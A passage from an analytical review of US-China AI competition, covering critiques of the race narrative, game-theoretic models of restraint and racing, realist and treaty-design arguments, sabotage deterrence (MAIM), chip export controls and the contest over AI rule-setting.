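Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he found no support for the story in China's public rhetoric or in the available evidence about its investments. *When the chips are down* (April 2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, examines the part that technology companies play. Rendall and colleagues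 cite both works in writing that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They liken this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. Some of the people telling the story probably believe it.

Critics think the story may start the race it describes, because a Chinese official who hears that America is racing for permanent dominance has a reason to race too. They also think it gives governments a reason not to regulate. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any safety rule could. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual states, after supporters warned that America would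 otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law.

Abiri grants for the sake of argument that states are competing and asks whether deregulation would help them win. It would help only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and the speed gained improves security on balance. Abiri disputes all three claims. On the first, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so a country that gave up its safety rules for a few months' lead might soon lose the lead too. But that figure covers only the recent past, and many people who favour racing expect leads to last once AI does most AI research. Abiri overstates how much rules help innovation, crediting environmental standards with having "created" the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. If good rules had no downside, governments would hardly need an international agreement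 before adopting them.

### How American is the story?

Americans often tell the story of an AI race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. That year, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and it used the contest with China to argue against particular regulations. In September 2026 Donald Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

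China's public statements contain much less of this. Several facts also suggest that neither government was treating AI as a race for survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were free to download. Rendall and colleagues add that the US has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which it probably would not do if it believed the next few years would decide who rules the world.

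Other evidence counts against this view. Abiri finds the language of competition in many countries, though he treats it as centered in the United States and China. The European Union announced in April 2025 that it meant to become a global leader in AI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, note that the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has called AGI the company's primary objective. Critics who count American companies' statements as part of an American narrative should count this statement as part of a Chinese one. Chinese suspicion also predates recent American slogans. Research cited by Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, found that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's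 abilities to American state power.

Public silence is also weak evidence about secret intentions. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". The evidence is also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because the other papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's research for much of what they say on this point, and two of the papers share two authors.

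A narrow version of the claim is defensible. The story that two governments are racing to superintelligence, with world domination as the prize, seems to come mainly from the United States. But China and the United States do compete over chips, exports and military uses of AI, and American talk of a race did not create that competition. The story has not prevented all cooperation, since the two governments agreed on the incident channel in the same month as Trump's slogan.

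### When restraint pays

Critics of the race often say its supporters have mistaken one game for another. An example with invented numbers shows what this means.

Two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. If both show restraint, each gets 6. If either races, a catastrophe follows with probability p, and it costs both states 20. If no catastrophe occurs, a lone racer gets 10 and the state that held back gets 0, while two racers get 4 each. State A can then expect these payoffs:

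| A's choice | If B shows restraint | If B races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 6 | −20p |
| Racing | 10 − 30p | 4 − 24p |

The lone racer's expected payoff, for example, is 10 − 30p, because the racer gains 10 with probability 1 − p and loses 20 with probability p.

If there is no danger, p is zero, and A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if B doesn't race, and 4 instead of 0 if B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 4 when they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and RAND researchers modelled the race to AGI the same way in 2025. Explaining the situation to the two governments would not help, because understanding it gives them a reason to race.

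With the danger included, racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile only if 10 − 30p is greater than 6, so p must be below 2/15, or about 13 percent. Above that level, a state does better to show restraint if its rival does. It still does better to race if its rival races, because 4 − 24p is greater than −20p whenever p is below 1. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each state prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so.

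States that fear a catastrophe more can cooperate with less trust. At p = 0.25, mutual restraint is worth 6 to A, racing alone 2.5, mutual racing −2 and restraint alone −5. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability q, then restraint is worth 6q − 5(1 − q) and racing is worth 2.5q − 2(1 − q), so restraint is better only if q is above roughly 46 percent. For other levels of danger, the threshold is 2(1 − p)/(13p), which is 87 percent when p is 0.15 and 15 percent when p is 0.5.

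Anyone who wants to persuade these governments therefore has to influence two beliefs, how dangerous racing is and what the rival will do. Evidence of danger reduces how much a government must trust its rival before it will hold back, but a government that puts the danger below 13 percent would race even against a rival it knew to be restrained. The race narrative pushes both beliefs toward racing, since it directs attention to the prize and describes the rival as unstoppable.

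Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, by different steps. They start with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone, and stress that only the order matters. First they cut the value of mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, but this leaves a prisoner's dilemma, since each side still does better by racing whatever the other does. Next they cut the value of racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. A rival could steal the leading system, for instance, or sabotage the data centre that runs it, and a racer that lost control of its own AI could not use it to dominate anyone. Finally they raise mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. They count loss of control against the lone racer only because it would prevent domination. Their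 case would be stronger if they also subtracted the harm that a catastrophe would do to the racer itself.

Their most useful point is that a state's own conduct affects what its rival does. A government that races because it expects the other to race makes that expectation come true. At p = 0.25 both then get −2, and each can say it was right about the other. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic.

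In the example, a state does better to race if its rival is racing, but only on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the probability of catastrophe from 25 percent to more than 37.5 percent, the state would do better to hold back.

### What could still keep states racing

The two governments may disagree about the danger. Suppose A puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and B at 5 percent. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, even though it thinks racing is dreadful. Persuading only one government achieves nothing in this case.

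Disagreement is likely because experts disagree. Amadori and colleagues sort them into three schools. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect the first country to build superintelligence to control it and to overpower everyone else. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect nobody to control it. Believers in the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power or ending civilisation. Many experts hedge between these positions, and governments presumably do too.

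This creates a problem for people who warn governments about AI. A government that believes in replacement sees little danger in superintelligence but also no decisive advantage, so it has no reason to race to build it. Warnings about how powerful AI could become might convert that government to the extinction doctrine, but they might also convert it to the dominance doctrine and start it racing. If China's leaders are not racing now, it may be because they do not believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues similarly note that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underestimate the risk of losing control of it, but are also less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. People who warn governments about the power of AI should therefore also present the evidence about control.

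Concern for relative gains is a further obstacle. So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. Suppose that A also values its lead over B, and counts each point of the lead as much as a point of its own payoff. Racing alone is then worth 20 − 40p, since without a catastrophe A gets 10 and is also 10 ahead. A now prefers mutual restraint only if the danger exceeds 35 percent, instead of 13. The argument for restraint still holds, but it requires much stronger evidence of danger. Even a very competitive state would rather stop at some level of risk, because a lead is worth nothing after a catastrophe that destroys both countries.

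Fear may matter more than ambition. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". In the example, if living under the rival's domination is as bad as a catastrophe, a state that holds back alone gets −20 instead of 0 when its rival succeeds. Mutual restraint is still the best outcome for both at p = 0.25, but a state now has to be 84 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it will do the same, instead of 46 percent. Two governments could therefore agree entirely about the danger and sincerely want to stop, yet still race because neither dares to stop first.

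People who hold the shared-gain view answer that rivals can begin with cooperation that would do them little harm if the other side cheated, and that they can try to make their promises believable.

### Research that rivals can share at low risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that one country can make everyone safer by solving a safety problem and giving away the solution, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s.

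Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible partly because the early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away secrets about the weapons. AI is less convenient. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also makes them perform better, so a country that gave such a method to a rival might be improving the rival's AI. They identify four things that could go wrong when rivals work together on safety:

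- The research could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than oneself.
- It could expose secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid in a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks.
- It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a "backdoor" in shared software.

They then apply these to four areas of work. They judge shared protocols favourably, because these mostly record what both sides already know. The two governments could agree, for example, on what counts as an "AI incident" and what a report of one should contain, without revealing their systems to each other. States sometimes bend international standards to favour their own companies, so protocols carry a political risk, though little technical risk.

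Research on verification is also fairly well suited to international cooperation. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Building verification tools need not improve anyone's AI. However, inspectors could learn about the hardware in a data centre, and a dishonest partner could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them. They also mention the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of limited resolution.

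Shared infrastructure and joint testing are riskier. A computer cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Testers often have to learn how to get the best performance from a system, and that knowledge is useful to anyone. For instance, testers found that models answered many questions much better when told to think step by step, and developers have since built this instruction into some products. Tests for false or biased answers reveal less than tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

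Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperating in each area but not the benefits, so a low-risk topic could still be useless. Verification is the topic most likely to bring a real benefit. If each government could check whether the other was training a large model, it would have better evidence about whether its rival was showing restraint. In the example, a state will hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival is doing the same. A shared definition of an incident may help the incident channel, but it does much less to build trust.

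### Making restraint credible

Fear of domination remains even if two governments trust each other's reports, because one of them may get far ahead without cheating. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure China in that situation. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would develop powerful AI but convince its adversaries that it would never use it to threaten their survival. This is different from slowing down, and it would make falling behind less frightening.

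They see two main obstacles to such a promise. The first is that AI could remove the penalties for breaking it. When a president breaks a promise today, allies become wary and other governments retaliate, but a country with overwhelming power might not care. The second is that intentions change. Today's officials may be sincere, but others will replace them, and the prospect of dominance might change even those who stay. Private diplomatic assurances solve neither problem, because a country that planned to attack would give the same assurances.

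Spending money to prove good faith does not solve them either. In many disputes an expensive gesture is convincing because only a sincere government would pay for it. Here an aggressive government would pay gladly, since it has the most to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready. Patell and Guest therefore prefer arrangements in which a country puts up something valuable and loses it only if it breaks its word. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. But it is unclear how many chips would be enough when the prize might be world dominance.

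They also suggest measures that Washington could begin sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI systems should behave. Congress could demand to be consulted before any first strike, including a covert one. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Each measure is weak alone, and some could backfire. For example, a government that suddenly publishes rules for AI-derived weapons may convince its rivals that it will soon have such weapons.

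Patell and Guest concede that none of this would fully reassure a government that was sure the United States was about to gain such power and intended to use it. But foreign governments are probably unsure whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain one first and what it would then do. If so, a promise only has to make attacking look worse than waiting, perhaps for the few years they need to catch up.

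The stronger measures would still be hard to obtain by persuasion. Giving up control of its own chips would be a severe limit on a government and the strongest kind of commitment it could make. A government that already feared its rival would be reluctant to accept such a limit, even though its promises would most need that backing. The measures that seem politically realistic, such as regular talks and published rules, give a rival less reason for trust.

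## The view that states commit only under pressure or for payment

Governments that don't trust each other's promises can still threaten or pay each other. Some scholars of world politics think that little else makes a state give up something it cares about. They need not object to summits and declarations, which require almost nothing of a government. But they think a state will make a commitment as demanding as limiting its own AI only if refusing would hurt it or agreeing would gain it something it wants more.

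### The realist argument

The claim is rooted in realism, the school of thought that explains world politics by power and fear. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) bases realism on five assumptions. No authority stands above states. Every state has some means of hurting the others. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may change even if they are good today. States want above all to survive. They think strategically about how to do so, but sometimes miscalculate.

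Nobody in this account has to be wicked. A state that wrongly trusts a rival may be conquered, while a state that wrongly distrusts one has usually just wasted money on weapons, so suspicion is the safer mistake. (This is less obvious for AI, since a state that races out of suspicion may lose control of what it builds.)

Mearsheimer accepts that states often cooperate, but he thinks the rules they agree on reflect the distribution of power and have almost no effect of their own. On this view, an AI treaty between the United States and China would record what each was already willing to do, and would last until one of them became strong enough to want something else. A realist would add that Gorbachev adopted the idea of common security when the Soviet Union could no longer afford the arms race.

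Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made a related argument against liberal institutionalists, who granted that states are selfish and have no ruler but thought institutions could still help them cooperate, mainly by making it harder to cheat. Grieco replied that they had misunderstood realists, who saw relative gains as an obstacle in addition to cheating. Even if two governments could verify every clause of an AI agreement, they might not sign it because one expected the other to gain more.

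Duncan Snidal's reply, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, shows that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. This concern matters much less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still if more than two states are competing. The AI contest has two leading competitors, which supports Grieco's argument, but Snidal's is stronger if the danger of losing control is large enough to make the contest an assurance game.

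Mearsheimer also has to explain why so many officials put faith in institutions that supposedly do nothing. He answers that Americans dislike realism and prefer a more comforting theory. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, find this hard to reconcile with the dominance of realist thinking in policy discussions. They have a point, though officials could also value institutions for reasons unrelated to restraining states.

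### Barrett on free-riding

The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion without assuming that states fear each other. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he studied treaties on shared problems such as pollution, where every country benefits from a clean-up whether or not it helps to pay, so each would like the others to do the work. Since nobody can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, a voluntary agreement tends either to attract few members or to require little of them. A treaty that every country has signed may require only what they would have done anyway.

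The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, barred its members from trading those chemicals with countries outside it. Once most of the big producers had joined, a country that stayed out lost its suppliers and customers. From 1990 the members also ran a fund that paid developing countries for the cost of switching. Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no comparable penalty for leaving.

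His favourite older case, the fur seal treaty of 1911, used both pressure and payment. Japan and Britain (on behalf of Canada) agreed to stop hunting seals at sea. In return, Russia and the United States gave them a share of the skins taken on land. All four refused to import skins from seals killed at sea.

As in these cases, a group of governments could cut off an outsider, because only a few suppliers make advanced chips. But a country that stays out of an AI agreement might gain much more than outsiders stood to gain in those cases. The penalty would have to be large enough to outweigh that gain, and other governments would have to impose it even on the United States or China.

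### RAND's model of the race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, three researchers at the American research organisation RAND worked out when a country would want to break an agreement to develop the technology slowly (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025).

The model has two identical countries, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. Each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The winner receives A and the other country receives a smaller amount, B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower one wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers harm from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

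If your rival holds back, accelerating raises your chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. That gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to you, but you also lose c. If the gain is larger than c, you both accelerate, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, you would rather hold back as long as your rival does. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, and it has the structure of an assurance game. In both cases, you do better to accelerate if your rival does, because you then lose c whatever you choose.

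For illustration, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. Racing alone then brings a gain of 0.2 × 80, or 16. Governments are in a prisoner's dilemma if they put the loss from an accelerated race at 10, but not if they put it at 25.

So the report's title describes only half of its result. As in the payoff example above, which half applies depends on how dangerous governments believe racing is, and evidence could change that belief without anyone threatening or paying them. Abraham and colleagues themselves expect countries to keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the danger is already large enough to make superintelligence a trust dilemma.

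Payment changes a different part of the formula. Suppose the winner promised to give the loser 20 of its prize. The winner would keep 80 and the loser would have 40, so racing alone would gain only 0.2 × 40, or 8. That is less than a cost of 10, so both countries would be willing to hold back if each trusted the other to do so. The loser would also have to trust the winner to pay.

In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each country can then sustain the other's restraint by holding back and warning that it will accelerate permanently if the other ever does. This can work if AGI is probably some way off and if both earn more from going slowly together than from racing together. It also requires each to notice when the other cheats.

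In the repeated version, paying a country for restraint gets more expensive as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to start bargaining early. Suppose that racing alone gains 16 and costs 10, and that each country picks one pace and sticks to it. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round, a country will hold back as long as restraint earns it about 0.7 more per round than racing would. If the chance is one in two, restraint has to earn it 6 more per round, about nine times as much.

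The model's builders say it leaves out a lot. Real countries are not identical, they disagree about the risks, and they don't fully control their companies. A country that comes second might do better than the winner by copying it cheaply. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a gloomier result by letting the countries interfere with each other. In its basic game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better to sabotage the other whatever the other does. New weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike all make the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared dangers that could threaten both countries' existence.

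### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes, roughly, that if states are going to sabotage each other's AI projects anyway, they should organise it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

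*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that because a state with superintelligence might make everyone else's nuclear forces useless, its rivals would prepare to attack the project whether or not anybody had written a paper about it. The paper also argues that they would be able to attack it, because data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and security at most AI companies is lax.

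MAIM is meant to make these attacks more predictable. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. If a state saw its rival begin one, it would start with covert sabotage. If that failed, it would move to overt cyberattacks and then physical strikes. The most extreme escalation would be attacking targets unrelated to AI. Throughout, the states would discuss what each considers intolerable and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout.

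Hendrycks and Khoja present this as a route to agreements. They think that wary rivals will not accept a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop violations, and that states will not hurry to let in inspectors without a strong reason, which the prospect of sabotage provides.

MAIM is plainly a threat by the test for coercion used here. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and others have called it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and the sabotage is self-defence. They may be right about who would be to blame, but a government that abandons a project because its rival would otherwise destroy it has not been persuaded of anything about AI.

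*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most systematic criticism of the threat of sabotage. MIRI favours an international halt to advanced AI development, but it doubts that this threat would stop superintelligence. Companies automate their research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line that would trigger sabotage. Sabotage would probably delay a project more than stop it, because developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. A state that believes it is competing for permanent security may consider a delay well worth risking.

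The strategy is also circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same difficulty its main objection. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that security at AI projects must therefore be good enough to keep out terrorists but bad enough to let foreign governments look in. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if projects become very hard to hack or sabotage, only threats of missile strikes would be left.

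Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. They also think MAIM would be useful against a state that kept racing, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions. These replies are reasonable, but they support a weaker claim than "deterrence can stop superintelligence". Hendrycks and Khoja seem to accept this, since they hope MAIM will hold for some years until states can move to something easier to verify.

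### Withholding chips

The United States has put pressure on China since 2022 by restricting sales of advanced AI chips. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe the effects as they appeared at an AI conference in Shanghai in July. People in the industry told Alvin Wang Graylin that chips from Huawei, China's main producer, were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese companies still trained their most advanced models largely on American-designed chips, which they used through partners abroad.

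The American chip controls are hard power, but they are an odd example of pressure to commit. The target of a threat can avoid the penalty by complying, but China cannot end the controls by promising to test its models, because Washington has not offered that bargain. The controls mainly deny China chips, and they would work as intended even if Beijing never changed its position. They could still indirectly bring China into negotiations, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that the American lead in AI made talks possible.

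Graylin judges that the controls do real harm to Chinese companies and that the companies' workarounds are imperfect. However, the companies have reorganised to live with the shortage, so each further restriction achieves less. Supporters of the controls say that the harm is intended and that the policy gains time. Critics reply that the workarounds will be permanent, while a future president can lift the restrictions.

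### Clubs with entry requirements

Treaty designers have tried to apply Barrett's lesson to AI, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews their proposals. One influence on them was a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which reported that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. The exceptions tended to concern trade or finance, and treaties with a means of enforcement did better.

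In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries, much as aviation authorities check whether a country supervises its airlines properly. To earn a certificate, a country would have to enforce safety standards on its own companies and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Certification alone would only provide information, but the trade restriction adds a threat that each member has to help carry out. The European Union already does something similar by itself, since its AI Act keeps systems that break its rules out of the European market.

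Other designs rely on payment. Members could share AI technology and computing resources with countries that have no advanced AI industry. Claire Dennis and colleagues point out that leading countries may like this too, since it gives their companies new markets. Several proposals would set up a joint international laboratory to build the most powerful systems. This case is harder to classify, because a country might join for safety or to get the technology, and only the second would be payment.

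The Montreal design worked because outsiders needed the members' markets more than the members needed theirs. An AI club that contained both the United States and China would have this advantage over almost everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues likewise say that if leading states adopted such an agreement, others would have a powerful incentive to sign. But a club without one of the two would struggle to shut that country out, and nobody is prepared to penalise both. Trade limits could therefore spread a deal between Washington and Beijing to the rest of the world, but they don't explain how the two would reach it.

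*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to prefer payment to pressure where both are possible. Its model concerns competing development teams, so it applies to states only by analogy. Each team either works safely or works faster without precautions, at the risk of a disaster in which it loses everything. If careless teams move one and a half times as fast, private and common interests conflict in the model when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, carelessness is better for everybody, and above it, teams choose safety on their own.

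A team can punish a careless rival by slowing it down, though this also slows the punisher somewhat. Punishment can make safe conduct win out when the risk is in the middle range, but when the risk is low it holds back progress needlessly. Rewards avoid this problem because they speed up careful teams instead. Copying what the other team did last time, which often sustains cooperation in repeated games, doesn't help here. These results assume that each team bears only its own disaster. If a disaster would strike everyone, rewarding a rival with more speed is riskier.

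### Trading chips for safety

The most obvious payment the United States could offer China is relief from export controls, which China keeps asking for. The two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. Little came of the talks, and Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the two sides had expected different conversations.

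A "chips for safety" deal would combine them, with America relaxing its controls and China committing to stronger safety measures. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Washington should reject this in 2026 as it did in 2024. His article suggests that America would be making a concession to get something China increasingly wants anyway. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Singer would rather have the two governments discuss how to test models, without revealing trade secrets or anything that would make the models more dangerous.

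Another objection, which he doesn't develop, is that chips are hard to take back once delivered, while a government can drop a safety promise whenever it likes. And if Beijing learns that it can sell safety measures, it has a reason to hold back the ones it would have adopted for free.

Graylin favours a smaller trade. The most common request he heard in Shanghai, ahead of better chips, was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. He proposes removing a few less sensitive companies on a trial basis, alongside a shared vocabulary for AI incidents and safety tests that both countries recognise. If China did not keep its side, the United States could put the companies back on the lists. Sceptics may object that such a concession gives China real capability in exchange for goodwill. He thinks they are right about Beijing's motives, but that the arrangement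 would still be better than nothing because it would give each side something to check.

Washington could reverse the small trade, which avoids the worst problem with the large one. The small trade would also achieve less, because a vocabulary and a set of recognised tests amount to disclosure at most. Nobody in this debate has said what China would accept in return for capping the size of its training runs. Several of the people Graylin spoke to on the Chinese side were willing to cooperate but did not expect the United States to honour an agreement.

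### What pressure gets wrong

The people Graylin met also argued that chip controls make AI less safe, because testing a model takes computing power and a company that is short of it will test less thoroughly. Several said that if America really cared about safety, it would let China have more chips.

This may be partly true, but they had an obvious interest in saying it. Graylin also reports that leading Chinese companies mostly treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, and already find the rules burdensome. A company with that attitude would probably use most of any extra computing power to build better models. The argument would be stronger if the chips went to institutes that do the testing, such as Shanghai AI Lab.

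A more serious problem is that pressure seems to confirm the race narrative. A Chinese official who wonders whether America wants safety or supremacy will notice which Chinese companies it blacklists. *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, an article in TIME, describes a simulation in which the players representing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the best chips are made, more likely. This was one person's judgement in a game, but real planners have to make similar judgements. Threats of sabotage might do less harm than chip controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect both sides to slow down if each can disrupt the other, whereas one-sided denial leaves the target trying to catch up.

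The strongest objection to this view is that threats themselves depend on shared beliefs. A state can deter a rival from crossing a line only if the rival knows where the line is and believes that the state cares about it. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but red lines for AI are less clear, and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* counts this among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

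The American and Chinese governments may not be worried about the same thing. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that more of China's influential figures than America's seem to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Graylin's contacts said that Chinese regulators mostly understand "safety" as control of information, and he found little concern among companies about losing control of AI. Singer is more hopeful, perhaps because he is looking at research institutes. A threat to sabotage any "intelligence recursion" would puzzle a Chinese official who thinks there is no such thing, and he might conclude that the Americans wanted an excuse to attack Chinese data centres.

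A leader who doubts the danger would first have to be convinced that it exists, and a threat can't do that. Burdensome limits may still need pressure behind them, but pressure without persuasion is likely to fail at the kind of limit its advocates have in mind. Payment without persuasion is likely to fail too, since a government can't pay another to stop doing something that neither can define.

### A case that would count against it

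The view risks being true by definition. States always have rivals, so a determined realist can find a threat behind any concession, and can usually point to some aid or trade if there is no threat. To be worth arguing about, the claim has to rule something out. It rules out a state accepting a burdensome limit on its conduct when no one was threatening it over that conduct or paying it to stop.

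A convincing case would have to meet three conditions. The state must have wanted what it gave up, since renouncing a useless weapon is no sacrifice. Officials must have known about the supposed threat or payment when they made the decision; it is not enough that a historian noticed it later. And the state must have kept to the limit. A signature alone is weak evidence of that, since the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and went on making them in secret.

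China's decision to stop testing nuclear weapons in 1996 comes close to a commitment made without pressure or payment, if Johnston is right that China was protecting its reputation. However, China had just finished a last series of tests. The equivalent for AI would be a leading country stopping a training run that it believed could win it the AI race, telling the other countries why, and asking for nothing in return.

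## The view that soft power serves national rivalry

A leading country that stopped a dangerous training run and asked for nothing in return might still benefit. Other governments would see the country as responsible, and might then prefer its rules and products. People who see soft power as a tool of rivalry think governments understand this well. In their view, AI diplomacy is mainly a contest over who writes the rules and who supplies the technology. Unlike Mearsheimer, they don't doubt that gentle methods can influence a government, but they expect attraction to affect the choice of supplier more than anyone's caution with AI.

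### Why writing the rules is worth something

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) makes the commercial argument from an American point of view. If a country adopts Chinese-style rules, American companies have to pay to adapt, while Chinese companies already comply. The paper's most concrete example is a Chinese standard for training data. A developer must sample 4,000 items from each source and blacklist the source if more than five percent contain "illegal and negative" information, which in practice includes facts the Communist Party dislikes. An American company that faced this rule in a small foreign market could build a special version, leave, or accept the censorship. Google had a similar choice in China, where it ran a censored search engine from 2006 until it gave up in 2010.

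China spreads its rules partly through technical standards bodies, to which it sent 505 proposals in 2025. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that people dispute whether such numbers show real influence, and they think infrastructure matters more. Since 2017, Chinese firms have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries. A ministry with Huawei equipment in its data centre and Chinese consultants advising it may copy Chinese rules simply because that is easiest.

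Much of this is still a forecast. The examples of joint AI standards come from Laos and Cambodia, two small countries already close to China. Basu (2026) also points out in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that censorship and internet shutdowns have spread to many countries, including democracies such as India and Indonesia, mostly for domestic reasons. A government's rules can therefore resemble China's without China having influenced them.

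Chinese officials call what is at stake *huayuquan*, usually translated as "discourse power". The last syllable can mean either a right or a power, so the word covers both having a voice and getting others to accept your terms. The idea resembles the agenda-setting that Nye counted as part of soft power, but it is more openly competitive. Many Chinese officials and scholars believe that Western countries have long held this power, for instance in deciding what counts as a violation of human rights, and that China should win its share.

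The word "safety" shows why this matters for AI. A think tank under China's industry ministry has published a safety benchmark with a category for "content safety", which covers territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. A model could fail such a test by accurately describing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. If most governments defined safety this way, they could all promise to test AI for safety and still do nothing about the risk of losing control of it.

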